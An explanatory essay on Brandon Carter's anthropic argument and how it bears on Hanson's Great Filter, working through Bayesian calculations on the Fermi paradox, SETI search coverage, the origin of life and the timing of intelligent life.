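# Brandon Carter's anthropic argument and the location of the Great Filter

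## What is the Great Filter, and what does Carter's argument have to do with it?

Astronomers have found no planet, star or galaxy beyond the Earth that looks as if anyone has colonised it. This is odd, given how many stars there are and how old they are. The Great Filter is a name for whatever explains it, meaning all the improbable steps between dead matter and a lasting civilisation that expands visibly through space. The economist Robin Hanson proposed the term in *The Great Filter* (1998), an essay about how much of the filter humanity has already passed. Part of Hanson's essay draws on an argument by the physicist Brandon Carter. Carter's paper *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983) argued that humans appeared so late in the Earth's habitable life because our evolution included at least one very improbable step. Carter made no claim about whether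 humanity will survive.

### The puzzle

Most people know the puzzle as the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, but the name is a poor fit. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (Gray, 2016) reviews what the three surviving lunch companions recalled in 1984. One remembered Fermi suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or that technological civilisations die too soon to manage it. None recalled him doubting that aliens exist. Michael Hart raised that doubt in 1975, arguing that intelligent beings elsewhere in the Galaxy would have colonised it by now, and that since they are not here, they do not exist. The term "Fermi paradox" first appeared in print in 1977.

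Gray also denies that there is a paradox, because Hart's conclusion assumes that interstellar travel is feasible, settlement is quick and colonies last for millions of years, and any of these assumptions could be false. That objection is fair, but the absence of extraterrestrials still needs explaining. *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), a reply, calls this the central question for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, whether or not it is called a paradox.

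The timescales make it hard to dismiss. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) note in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years. The Galaxy is about a hundred times older than that. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, puts the average age of the Galaxy's rocky planets at about 7 billion years. If technology usually takes as long to evolve as it did here, the average civilisation elsewhere would have arisen 2.5 billion years before ours.

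Mills and colleagues use "Fermi paradox" for the lack of any trace of aliens on Earth, and "Great Silence", a phrase the writer David Brin used in 1983, for the lack of any sign of them elsewhere. Hanson used the two names interchangeably. The distinction matters because a failed radio search bears on the Great Silence but hardly at all on the Fermi paradox.

### The filter and its size

Hanson's best guess at the path from dead matter to a colonised universe has nine steps, and he did not mean the list to be complete:

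1. the right star system, with organic compounds in it
2. something that reproduces, such as the molecule RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. humanity's present stage
9. a "colonisation explosion" that spreads from star to star

The past filter is made up of the improbable steps before our present stage. The future filter is whatever lies between the eighth item and the ninth, which could be many things, from nuclear war to some unknown obstacle to star travel.

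We can estimate the size of the whole filter from the absence of any visible expansion. Suppose N stars are close enough and old enough that an expansion starting at any of them would have reached us or become visible by now. If each star has a chance p of producing one, the expected number of expansions is N times p. With N at about 10²² and p at 10⁻²⁰, the expected number is 100, and the chance of finding none is e⁻¹⁰⁰, less than one in 10⁴³. With p at 10⁻²², the expected number is one, and the chance of finding none is about 37 per cent, which would be unremarkable. So p cannot be much larger than 10⁻²², or about one expansion per 10²² stars. Hanson reaches this figure in an appendix by adding up the chances over every place and time from which an expansion at nearly the speed of light could have arrived. In his main text he writes of a "billion trillion" stars, which is 10²¹, but a factor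 of ten makes little difference here.

The limit applies to the path as a whole, and that is where the worry about the future comes from. The chance of completing the path is the chance of reaching our stage multiplied by the chance of going on from there:

p(past) × p(future) ≲ 10⁻²²

If one star in a million produces something like us, then at most one such civilisation in 10¹⁶ goes on to expand, but if only one star in 10²² gets this far, the empty sky puts no limit on our prospects. The easier it is to reach our stage, the harder it must be to expand from there, which is why Hanson regards evidence of extraterrestrials as bad news, though valuable. This arithmetic cannot settle how the filter is actually divided between our past and our future.

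### How much is the silence worth?

All of this leans on one observation, that nobody is out there expanding, and some astronomers think the observation is much weaker than it sounds. Bayes' rule makes the complaint precise. Take two hypotheses, A and B, and some evidence E. The prior is how probable each hypothesis seemed before the evidence came in. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. The rule is that the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods:

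P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

Suppose someone gives a 50 per cent probability to radio beacons being common in our part of the Galaxy and 50 per cent to there being none. A survey then finds nothing. If the survey had only a 1 per cent chance of detecting a beacon when beacons are common, the likelihood of finding nothing is 0.99 if they are common and 1 if there are none. The probability that beacons are common therefore falls from 50 per cent to 49.7 per cent. If the survey had had a 99 per cent chance of detecting one, the same result would have lowered that probability to about 1 per cent.

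Radio searches so far look much more like the poor survey. In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) treated the possible signals as a space of eight dimensions, including position, frequency, bandwidth, sensitivity and how often the signal repeats. They bounded it at transmitters as powerful as the Arecibo telescope's planetary radar and at roughly the distance of the Galaxy's centre. They calculated that the large radio surveys had together covered about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of this space, which is like judging the Earth's oceans by some 8,000 litres of seawater, enough to fill a large hot tub. Searches have continued since, and *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (2025) points out that a telescope beam takes in many background stars besides its target. Including those stars raises the number surveyed but changes the fraction of the space searched less, because Wright and colleagues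 had already counted the whole volume inside the beam.

By Bayes' rule, an incomplete search is weak evidence of complete absence, although Gray concluded that it cannot be evidence at all. In *Undetected Past Contacts with Technological Species*, Grimaldi (2026) calculated how many signals must have reached the Earth unnoticed since 1960 for there to be a 95 per cent chance of a detectable one today. For sources within a few hundred light years, the required number can exceed the number of habitable planets in that range. Poor search coverage may explain why we have detected nothing, but it gives little reason to expect a nearby signal soon.

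Hanson's essay predates the hot-tub calculation by two decades, but it offers a reply of sorts, because his argument never depended on anyone sending radio signals. He expected competition to drive colonisation. Among many descendants with different wishes, only a few need to leave, and those who travel and multiply end up outnumbering those who stay at home. Colonists also rearrange what they find. Enough solar collectors around a star would visibly change its light, and a thorough civilisation might take the star apart. We would know if anyone had rearranged the Earth, most of the asteroid belt or most of the nearby stars. Our Galaxy also looks much like its neighbours, so it is hard to believe that somebody has set it aside as a nature reserve in an otherwise developed universe.

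The two sides are, to a fair extent, talking about different aliens. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, call a civilisation "loud" if it expands fast, lasts long and visibly changes the space it holds, and "quiet" if it fails on any of these counts. They grant that quiet aliens are hard to find. But the Great Filter, by definition, concerns loud aliens, and we can learn little about those from the hot tub comparison.

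We would notice only some loud civilisations. Any civilisation that uses starlight on a large scale must give off waste heat, which telescopes can detect in the infrared. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2026) describes an earlier search of about 100,000 galaxies that found no such glow, but that search could exclude only civilisations capturing more than roughly 50 to 80 per cent of a galaxy's light. A later search of about three million galaxies also found nothing, but it constrains only galaxies cloaked completely, at very low temperatures. So a civilisation that took a tenth of its galaxy's light could easily have escaped notice. In searches of single stars, dust can be mistaken for waste heat because it also glows in the infrared. *Project Hephaistos* (2026) reports Webb telescope observations of two candidate Dyson spheres (structures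 built around a star to harvest its energy), and dust-shrouded galaxies are a natural explanation for such candidates.

Civilizations might also expand quietly on purpose. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that self-extending machine industry could spread slowly and quietly, and that this may be the rational way to expand. Hanson objects that such explanations must hold almost everywhere, even among rivals who would gain by acting differently. His objection seems right for a filter of 10²², though it assumes that acting differently would be detectable.

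The speed of expansion causes a subtler difficulty. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if civilisations expand at more than about three quarters of the speed of light, we would probably not see their territory, because they would probably have already reached anyone well placed to see it. In their model, loud civilisations now hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, even though our sky looks empty. The figure of one in 10²² assumes that expansions have started at a constant rate through cosmic history. In the later model, the rate climbs steeply with time, so most expansions are too recent for their light to have reached us. Each civilisation ends up with between 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁷ galaxies, which at 10¹¹ stars per galaxy means one success per 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁸ stars. This filter is smaller than the one in the 1998 essay but still enormous.

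Wright and colleagues point out that visitors to the Solar System need not have stayed, and that hardly anyone has searched it for small machines. Crawford answers that we at least know nobody took over the Earth, because our evolutionary history is intact. That is true, but the observation is biased, because any species that evolved on its planet will find that nobody took the planet over first.

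### What Carter claimed

Carter was thinking about biases of this sort long before the Great Filter had a name. He raised the idea in a talk at Princeton in 1970 and again at an astronomical symposium in 1973, which Ellis (2011) records in his *Editorial note to "Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology"*. Carter published it in 1974 in *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, where he called it the "anthropic principle". The principle is that the conditions necessary for our presence as observers restrict what we can expect to observe. The more general term is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only certain situations contain observers.

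The 1974 paper was about physics and did not discuss evolution. Some physicists had noticed that the age of the universe matches a large number built from the strength of gravity, and had proposed exotic theories to explain the match. Carter, following Robert Dicke, thought no exotic theory was necessary. Observers like us need heavy elements made by earlier stars and a star that is still burning, so we were bound to find the universe at about the age of a typical star.

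Nine years later, in the 1983 paper, Carter set out his reasoning in terms of Bayes' rule, warned that the likelihoods must allow for selection effects, and applied the method to the history of life. He concluded that the chain leading to us contained "at least one but probably not more than two" links that were highly improbable in the time available. He based this on the coincidence that we arrived roughly halfway through the Sun's life, although nothing obvious connects the pace of evolution with how long a star burns. He added that civilisations like ours are therefore likely to be exceedingly rare.

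Hanson's essay is dated September 1996 at the end and September 1998 at the top. It cites Carter's 1983 paper and thanks him for comments. Hanson took from Carter a way of looking for improbable steps in Earth's past, where a large part of the filter might already lie behind us. Mills and colleagues go further and describe the Great Filter as depending on Carter's model. That overstates the connection, because the limit of one in 10²² comes from the absence of visible alien civilizations. If Carter were wrong about evolution, the limit would still hold, but one of the better reasons for hoping that the filter is mostly in the past would be weaker.

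The two arguments also end at different stages. Carter's stops at a scientific civilisation, the eighth item on Hanson's list, and gives no probability for the ninth. In the discussion printed after the paper, the astronomer W. H. McCrea remarked that some catastrophe seemed to play an essential part in the scheme, almost as though evolution had to anticipate it. Carter replied that he preferred the word "cut-off", meaning a natural limit such as the ageing of the Sun, and that our development had not required one. Without any cut-off, he said, advanced life would eventually become far more common, mostly at much later dates. He thought "catastrophe" would better suit a man-made ecological disaster, which one might well discuss with reference to the anthropic principle but which had "nothing directly to do with the considerations that I have presented". To draw conclusions about humanity's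 prospects from his improbable step, one needs a further premise that Carter's argument did not use, namely that we see no sign of other civilisations.

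## Does our existence alone show that life starts easily?

Carter argued that our existence leaves open whether life is common or rare. The Earth is the one plainly habitable planet that anyone has examined closely, and it has life, but he thought this was worthless as evidence that life starts easily. The question matters for the Great Filter because, if life does start easily, its origin cannot make up much of the past filter, and more of the improbability has to lie in later steps, some of them perhaps in our future. Carter explained his reasoning before he turned to our late arrival, and it is separate from his argument about timing, which reaches a stronger conclusion.

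### The mousetrap

Carter's introductory example is a barn that is losing wheat. Theory A is that mice are eating it, theory B is that rats are, and the two seem equally plausible. Somebody sets a trap, and the first animal caught is a mouse. Whether this supports theory A depends on the trap. If rats set it off as easily as mice do, the catch is evidence for theory A, since the first catch is likely to be a mouse in a barn full of mice and unlikely to be one in a barn full of rats. But if it is an ordinary mousetrap, which a rat would hardly ever set off, the first catch would almost certainly be a mouse on either theory, as long as the barn had a few mice, so we still don't know which animal is eating the wheat.

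Carter described this as a difference between two probabilities. The raw probability, p₀, comes straight from the theory and ignores how anyone gets hold of the evidence. The selected probability, pₛ, takes into account the conditions S that had to hold for the observation to happen at all:

pₛ(E) = p₀(E | S)

Bayes' rule gives the right answer only with the selected probability. Experimenters already know they must account for the limitations of their instruments. Carter uses the anthropic principle as a reminder that S also includes our own limitations as living organisms.

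Now let theory A be that life is common on habitable planets, and theory B that it is very rare even where conditions are good. The evidence E is that the first habitable planet we examined has life. The raw probability of E is high on theory A and tiny on theory B. But the first planet that any living observers get to examine is their own, and their own planet has life on it whichever theory is true. Both selected probabilities are 1, so Bayes' rule gives:

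P(common | E) / P(rare | E) = (1 / 1) × P(common) / P(rare)

In this calculation, our existence does not change the odds that life starts easily. Someone who began at 50 per cent stays there, as does someone who began at one in a million. The calculation does not support the view that life is rare, either.

Carter credited Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, with making the point earlier, in 1981. Crick wrote that "this argument is false", referring to the usual inference from our existence that life is common, and suggested calling it the "statistical fallacy".

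Carter agreed that finding life on a randomly chosen habitable planet would favour the view that life is common, because that planet could easily have been lifeless. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, likewise conclude that finding a single independent origin of life, even on Earth, would be much stronger evidence than anything we have now. The early date of life on our own planet is separate evidence, with its own selection effects.

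### Whitmire's objection

Whitmire (2022), in *Abiogenesis*, accepts that we had to find ourselves on a planet where life began, but denies that we can therefore learn nothing from life having begun here. (Abiogenesis is the origin of life from nonliving matter.) Whitmire thinks Carter made a mistake that the philosopher Clark Glymour described in 1980 as the problem of old evidence. If we already know a fact, its probability seems to be 1 on every hypothesis, so nothing we already know could ever support a theory. Yet scientists use old evidence all the time. Astronomers had known about an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein published general relativity, and they still counted it as strong evidence for the theory.

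Whitmire's remedy is to work out the likelihoods as if the evidence had not come in yet. Suppose a coin has landed heads three times, and it is either fair or has heads on both sides. If we set both likelihoods to 1 because the tosses are over, we learn nothing about the coin, which is absurd. Before the tosses, three heads had a probability of 1/8 with the fair coin and 1 with the two-headed one. With equal priors:

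P(fair | 3 heads) = (1/8) / (1/8 + 1) = 1/9

Another of Whitmire's examples, about conception, is closer to the case of life. You exist whether or not your parents used contraception, so by what Whitmire takes to be Carter's reasoning, your existence is no evidence about whether they did. But if the chance of conception is 0.85 per year without contraception and 0.01 with it, and we reason from before your conception with equal priors, the probability that your parents used none is 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.01), or about 99 per cent. Whitmire applies the same reasoning to the Earth. Before life began, it was more likely to arise on Earth if life starts easily than if it does not. The Earth was then a lifeless planet like any other, so whatever we conclude about it should apply to others like it.

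Whitmire compares the expected time τ for life to start, which depends on chemistry, with the habitable window T, which depends mostly on the Sun. He argues that two quantities with unrelated causes will seldom fall within a factor of ten of each other. As a check, he compared about 3,000 radioactive half-lives with the Earth's orbital period and found only 38 between a tenth of a year and ten years. So he considers just two hypotheses, that τ is far shorter than T ("easy") or far longer ("hard").

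In the 2022 paper he used this comparison to set the priors, and gave easy life a prior probability of nearly 1. That assumes most of what he wanted to show. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, calls this a mistake and uses the comparison to set the likelihoods instead. If life is easy, it is almost sure to start within the window, so the likelihood is about 1. If it is hard, the likelihood is some number ε below 1/10. The limit of 1/10 makes sense if the chance of life starting is constant over time, because a step with an expected time of 10T then has a chance of 1 − e⁻⁰·¹, or about 9.5 per cent, of happening within T. With equal priors:

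P(easy | life on Earth) = 1 / (1 + ε) > 1 / 1.1 ≈ 0.91

The figure of 0.91 follows from the equal priors and the assumed ε, and nobody has measured either. It is also only a minimum. If ε is 10⁻²⁰, the same formula makes easy life practically certain. We should be suspicious of Whitmire's method because it assigns a lower probability to a theory the rarer that theory makes life, without taking into account the number of planets on which life might have started.

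### Which planet are we talking about?

Whitmire is right that old evidence can support a theory. Jefferys (2007), in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, seems to diagnose Glymour's puzzle correctly. A likelihood follows from the theory and doesn't depend on when anyone learned the evidence. For example, Newtonian mechanics predicted no unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit both before and after astronomers observed one. Setting the probability of E to 1 because we know E, and then updating on E, uses the same evidence twice. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, also holds that ordinary Bayesian reasoning can handle the problem.

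But Carter did not make Glymour's mistake. In the barn example, both likelihoods are about 1 because the trap catches only mice. They are about 1 even before anyone sets the trap, so it makes no difference whether there is already a mouse in it. Whitmire writes that if Carter were correct, likelihoods would always equal 1 once the evidence exists. This does not follow, because Carter held that a second inhabited planet, chosen at random, would be evidence that life is common, and nothing in his reasoning implies that it would stop being evidence once we knew about it.

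The disagreement is over what the evidence is. Whitmire's calculation is correct for the statement "this planet, chosen in advance, has life". Alien surveyors would have that evidence if they picked the young Earth at random and came back four billion years later to find forests. They would learn a good deal about how easily life starts, because they could easily have found bare rock. Our evidence is closer to "some planet has life, and we are on it", because we picked Earth afterwards, as the planet we live on. If life had started somewhere else instead, the observers there would be drawing conclusions from their own planet.

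Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, illustrate this with an urn that holds red and white balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws balls while you sleep and wakes you only when a white one comes out. When you wake, you know that the urn had at least one white ball, but you have learned almost nothing about how many, because you would have slept through any number of red ones.

The conception example is persuasive because it mixes up two questions. In real life, some couples use contraception and others don't, and far more pregnancies happen in the second group, so a child can reasonably infer something about its parents. Carter's question, however, is whether it is easy or hard for life to start on Earth-like planets in general. Whitmire recognizes the difference, and his 2025 paper includes a version in which conception is either easy for everybody or hard for everybody, where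 he gets 0.91 again. But if conception were hard for everybody, some people would still be born, given enough couples, and each of them could run Whitmire's calculation and conclude that conception was easy.

Our existence can still be evidence in some cases. Whitmire points out that it refutes the hypothesis that an asteroid destroyed all life on Earth a million years ago, since nobody would be on Earth now if that had happened. But observers can exist whether life is common or rare, provided that there are enough planets.

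### How many planets are enough?

Suppose there are N habitable planets and life starts on each with probability p, independently of the others. To keep things simple, suppose too that life always leads to observers in the end. (If it doesn't, p can stand for the chance of both together.) The probability that a planet named in advance has life is p. The probability that at least one planet does is:

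1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e⁻ᴺᵖ (for small p)

With N at 10²⁰, chosen only for illustration, the two probabilities come apart like this:

| Chance of life per planet (p) | A planet named in advance has life | At least one planet has life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | practically 1 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | practically 1 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.63 |
| 10⁻²² | 10⁻²² | 0.01 |

In the first two rows, finding life favours the higher value of p by nine billion to one for the alien surveyors, but favours neither value for us. If the rival theory instead puts p at 10⁻²², it is unlikely that anyone would exist anywhere, and our existence favours the higher value by about a hundred to one. Our existence therefore does count against theories on which p is well below 1/N.

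Carter allowed for this in his barn example, where he said the mousetrap result holds "unless mice were very rare indeed". He did not repeat the warning for planets. Strictly, he didn't have to, because he had put our existence among the conditions S, and given those conditions the likelihoods are exactly 1. The fact that anybody exists at all then has to go into the priors. Carter wrote that there is no absolute distinction between facts treated as conditions and facts treated as evidence, so long as we take them into account. But it is easy to forget to include this fact in the priors, and a careless reader could conclude that our existence is compatible with any value of p above zero.

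Balbi and Lingam calculated how our existence changes estimates of p, the chance of life per habitable planet, for different numbers of such planets in the Milky Way. They used a log-uniform prior, which gives equal probability to each factor of ten in p, and cut it off at 10⁻¹⁵. Before they took life on Earth into account, p had a 95 per cent probability of being above about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. Afterwards, this lower bound rose to 0.015 if the Galaxy has ten habitable planets, but only to 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ if it has ten thousand, and to 10⁻⁷ if it has ten million. More planets make our existence weaker evidence for a high p, because life had more chances to start somewhere, although people often argue that with so many planets life must be common. The result also depends heavily on the prior. With a prior that favoured very small values of p, the bound stayed within a few times 10⁻¹⁵ throughout.

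Nobody seems to have published a rebuttal aimed at Whitmire by name. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) come closest in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, which treats the problem in general. They imagine a reasoner called Alice and take everything she knows, including her memories, as evidence. Let M be the number of observers in the universe and a the minute chance that any given one has exactly Alice's memories. The chance that Alice exists is then about aM, so her existence favours a universe with many observers. If she stops there, she gets startling results. With log-uniform priors and no evidence but her own existence, she could conclude from a jail cell, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that life starts on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

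Brewer and colleagues think this goes too far, and they add a second factor. Alice is one observer among M, so the chance that she is the one doing the reasoning is 1/M. For any universe with at least one observer, the two factors cancel:

(a × M) × (1 / M) = a

The only remaining term is the probability that the universe contains any observers, which is the formula used for the last column of the table. They conclude that Alice's existence is evidence against the chance of observers per planet being below roughly 1/N, but is close to neutral among higher values. This supports Carter, but adds a limit that he did not state for planets.

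Anyone who rejects the second factor can still get something like Whitmire's answer. The self-indication assumption (SIA), the rule that one's existence favours hypotheses on which more observers in one's situation exist, has much the same effect as leaving out that factor. Whitmire mentions SIA as possible extra support and notes that it is controversial. But the conclusion would depend mostly on SIA, since the problem of old evidence gives no reason to prefer one description of our evidence to the other.

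If there are about as many habitable planets as stars in Hanson's estimate, the limit of 1/N means that our existence is compatible with a chance of life of around 10⁻²² per planet. A step that improbable could explain the empty sky without any part of the Great Filter being in our future, though our existence gives us no reason to think that the origin of life was that hard.

### Counting ourselves in the Drake equation

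In March 2026, Baak and Snoek's *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* applied Whitmire's objection to the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the Galaxy are sending out detectable signals. The equation multiplies the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions (such as the fraction of stars with planets and the fraction of those planets that develop life) and by how long the signals last. Baak and Snoek accept Whitmire's argument and infer that humanity should count as one observed civilisation. Our existence would then be evidence against any version of the equation that makes us very improbable.

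They write n for the expected number of such civilisations in the observable universe. The chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is 0.051, so they exclude lower values with 95 per cent confidence. Scaling down by the number of stars gives a lower limit of 8 × 10⁻¹³ for the Galaxy.

Baak and Snoek then applied the limit to a well-known 2018 analysis in which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord drew each factor in the equation at random from a wide range of values. In Baak and Snoek's rerun, 26 per cent of the draws gave fewer than one expected civilisation in the observable universe, which they took to mean that we are alone. When they removed the draws below their limit, that share fell to 2.4 per cent. For the Galaxy, the share fell only from 48 to 32 per cent. They also calculated that if n is exactly 1, there is a 42 per cent chance that at least one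 other civilisation exists.

Although the paper is presented as an application of Whitmire's argument, its likelihood is the probability of at least one civilisation somewhere, as in the last column of the table. One can accept that likelihood without accepting anything Whitmire wrote about old evidence. It also doesn't support his conclusion that life starts easily, because an n of 0.051 spread over 10²¹ habitable planets gives a chance of about 5 × 10⁻²³ per planet.

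The choice of the observable universe is harder to defend. Baak and Snoek reject a limit based on the Galaxy alone because a civilisation could have arisen around any suitable star, so all available stars should count. But stars too far away for us to see could also have produced civilisations. Suppose the whole universe is a billion times larger than the part we can observe, and n is only 10⁻⁸. There would still be about ten civilisations, each probably alone in its observable region and able to calculate, wrongly, that n must be above 0.051. The fall from 26 to 2.4 per cent therefore depends on the universe not extending far beyond the part we can see.

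## Why did Carter take our late arrival as a sign of improbable evolution?

Our existence barely changes the odds between common and rare life, because any observers must live on a planet with life. Carter therefore looked at the timing of our arrival, which could have been different. Observers could appear at any stage of their star's lifetime, and we appeared about halfway through the Sun's.

### The three cases

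By Carter's figures, evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation on Earth, and the Sun can keep conditions here favourable for about 10 billion years, which he used as the habitable window, T. He assumed that these two timescales are unrelated. Evolution is slow because living things are complicated, while stars burn slowly because gravity is weak.

Carter wanted to know the expected time, τ, that evolution would take on average to produce observers on a planet like ours if the Sun never ran out. Nobody knows τ. Carter estimated that strong selection aimed steadily at producing us would have done so tens of thousands of times faster than evolution actually did. But selection favours whatever helps at the time, and conditions change, so a lineage can adapt from sea to land and then back to sea. Some features, such as eyes, seem to evolve easily, but wings evolved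 in only a few lineages, and as far as he knew, no organism had ever evolved ordinary wheels. He concluded that biologists could not yet tell whether τ was much shorter than T or much longer.

Suppose first that τ is much shorter than T. Then observers should have appeared early in the Sun's life, but we appeared late. Carter could think of no particular reason why we should have arrived so much later than the average, so he rejected this case on the evidence.

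If τ were instead about equal to T, our date would be unremarkable, but two quantities with unrelated causes would have to match by luck. Carter thought this case could be "set aside in advance" and deserved serious attention only if convincing evidence turned up against both of the others.

The remaining possibility is that τ, the time observers typically take to evolve, is much longer than T, the time their star allows. On most planets, the star would then die before any observers evolved. Observers would exist only on the few planets where evolution finished within T. They would already be very lucky, with no reason to expect the still greater luck of evolving in the first few million years, so they should find that evolution took up a fair part of T, as we do.

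We observe that our actual evolution time is close to T. It would be a second coincidence if τ were also close to T, but nobody has observed that, and Carter explained the first coincidence without having to believe in the second. He called the result "rather strong evidence" that τ is much longer than T, though he admitted that an argument from probabilities could not be watertight. He added that science fiction writers had no grounds for assuming that 4 billion years is typical.

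### A worked example

How much of this follows from the date alone? To find out, suppose that a single trial-and-error step separates the young Earth from observers. A trial-and-error step has a constant chance of success per unit of time, so failure today leaves tomorrow's chance unchanged. If its expected time is much longer than the habitable window, it is a hard step. The chance that it happens within the window is:

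P(success within T) = 1 − e^(−T/τ)

For a hard step, this is close to T/τ.

If we had picked the Earth in advance, the probability density for observers arriving at time t would be (1/τ)e^(−t/τ). (A density of 0.1 per billion years means roughly a 1 per cent chance for each hundred million years.) But nobody could be here to date a failure, so we have to divide by the chance of success:

f(t | success within T) = (1/τ)e^(−t/τ) / (1 − e^(−T/τ))

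With T at 10 billion years and arrival at 4.5 billion, roughly the present age of the Earth, the results are:

| Expected time τ (billion years) | Chance of success within T | Density at 4.5, planet picked in advance | Density at 4.5, given success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically 1 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 1 | practically 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.064 | 0.101 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.100 |

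The last column gives the likelihoods to use in Bayes' rule. They support Carter's rejection of the first case, since a τ of a hundred million years is practically ruled out and even a billion years is about nine times less likely to produce our date than ten billion. But the last two rows are almost the same, so our date doesn't let us distinguish a step that usually succeeds within the window from one that fails on 99 planets out of 100. A τ of about 17 billion years fits best, but its likelihood is less than 2 per cent higher than that of an infinitely long τ.

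A lottery works the same way. If millions of people buy a ticket every week for ten years, the wins will be spread evenly over that period, whether the odds are one in a million or one in a billion. So if the odds are long, you can learn almost nothing about how long they are from the date of a win.

The last two columns differ because of selection. For a planet picked in advance, arrival at 4.5 billion years would favour a τ of 10 billion years over a τ of 1,000 billion by 64 to one. Bostrom writes in *Anthropic Bias* (2002) that without the selection effect our date would have counted against a long τ just as much as against a short one. That is a bit strong, because τ would have to exceed 10²⁷ years before the third column fell as low as it does for a τ of a hundred million. But he is right that our date would have counted against a long τ, and it would have counted heavily against Carter's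 third case.

Dividing by the chance of success also assumes that somebody was going to succeed somewhere. In *The Sap Also Rises*, Earman (1987) warns that anthropic arguments in cosmology tend to neglect the probability, under each theory, that life arises at all, and the warning applies here too. If there were only one habitable planet anywhere, we would have to multiply by the chance of success again, which would bring back the 64-to-one preference for a τ of 10. With 10²⁰ habitable planets, somebody is almost certain to succeed unless τ is above about 10²⁹ years, so we can leave this factor out. Carter assumed an infinite universe, in which even the rarest cases occur somewhere.

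If we had instead appeared after only half a billion years, our date would have favoured the easy step. The density given success would have been 0.61 for a τ of one billion years and 0.10 for a τ of 1,000 billion, a ratio of about six to one. This is decent evidence, but much weaker than the evidence our actual date provides against a τ of a hundred million years.

The length of the window is also open to revision. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, cut it to about 6 billion years, because later work suggested that the ageing Sun will make the Earth too hot long before it runs out of hydrogen. With T at 6, the densities for a τ of 10 and 1,000 become 0.141 and 0.166. Our date now slightly favours the harder step, by a ratio of 1.2. That is still far too little to decide between them. (With several hard steps, a shorter window matters much more.)

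### The choice of prior

The date of our arrival does little to show whether τ, the expected time for intelligence to evolve, is about equal to the Sun's lifetime or much longer, so Carter's preference for "much longer" has to come from the prior. He reasoned that τ could take a wide range of values, and only a small part of that range is close to the Sun's lifetime. A log-uniform prior on τ lets us calculate the probability of each case.

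We count τ as about equal to T if it is within a factor of ten either way, so between 1 and 100 billion years. Our prior runs from a million years to 10²⁰ years. Of the fourteen factors of ten in that range, three are in the short case, two in the middle case and nine in the long one. The first row below shows the result of multiplying this prior by the likelihoods for one step. The other rows use different priors.

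| Prior | τ under 1 billion years | 1 to 100 billion | Over 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 10⁶ to 10²⁰ years | 21% → 0.1% | 14% → 16% | 64% → 84% |
| Log-uniform, 10⁶ to 10¹² years | 50% → 0.4% | 33% → 63% | 17% → 37% |
| Uniform in the rate 1/τ, from 0 to one per million years | 99.9% → 5% | 0.1% → 93% | 0.001% → 2% |

The first prior supports Carter's conclusion. But the odds of the long case against the middle one were already 4.5 to one before we looked at the date, and looking at it raises them only to 5.3 to one. Nearly all of the long case's advantage comes from assuming that τ could be as high as 10²⁰ years. If we cap τ at 10¹² years, the middle case is more likely than the long one.

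The third prior treats every value of the rate as equally probable, but it is not neutral, because it assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to evolution taking less than a billion years on average. Our date then raises τ only as far as necessary, into the middle range. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) proposes another way to express ignorance, based on the logarithm of a logarithm. Such a rule gives the range from one chance in 10 to one in 10¹⁰ the same probability as the range from one in 10¹⁰ to one in 10¹⁰⁰.

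A wide log-uniform prior seems the fairest of these for someone who knows as little about evolution as Carter thought we do. He considered it "by no means implausible" that τ is more than 10¹⁰ times as long as T, and a cap at 10¹² years seems hard to justify. But anyone with a good biological reason to expect observers to take several billion years, such as a slow atmospheric change that life has to wait for, should put more weight on the middle case, and our arrival date would give them no reason to change that weight.

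The choice of prior also matters less for a weaker conclusion. Carter illustrates a hard step with a die. Two sixes in a row are easy to get in hundreds of throws, but they count as hard if there is time for only a dozen. The average wait is 42 throws, and the chance of getting them within twelve is about 24 per cent. This hard step therefore takes, on average, only three and a half times as long as the time allowed, which the table would put in the middle case. The first prior gives a 92 per cent probability that success within the window was less likely than not, and the second gives 68 per cent. Only the third, which gives 12 per cent, still counts against this conclusion.

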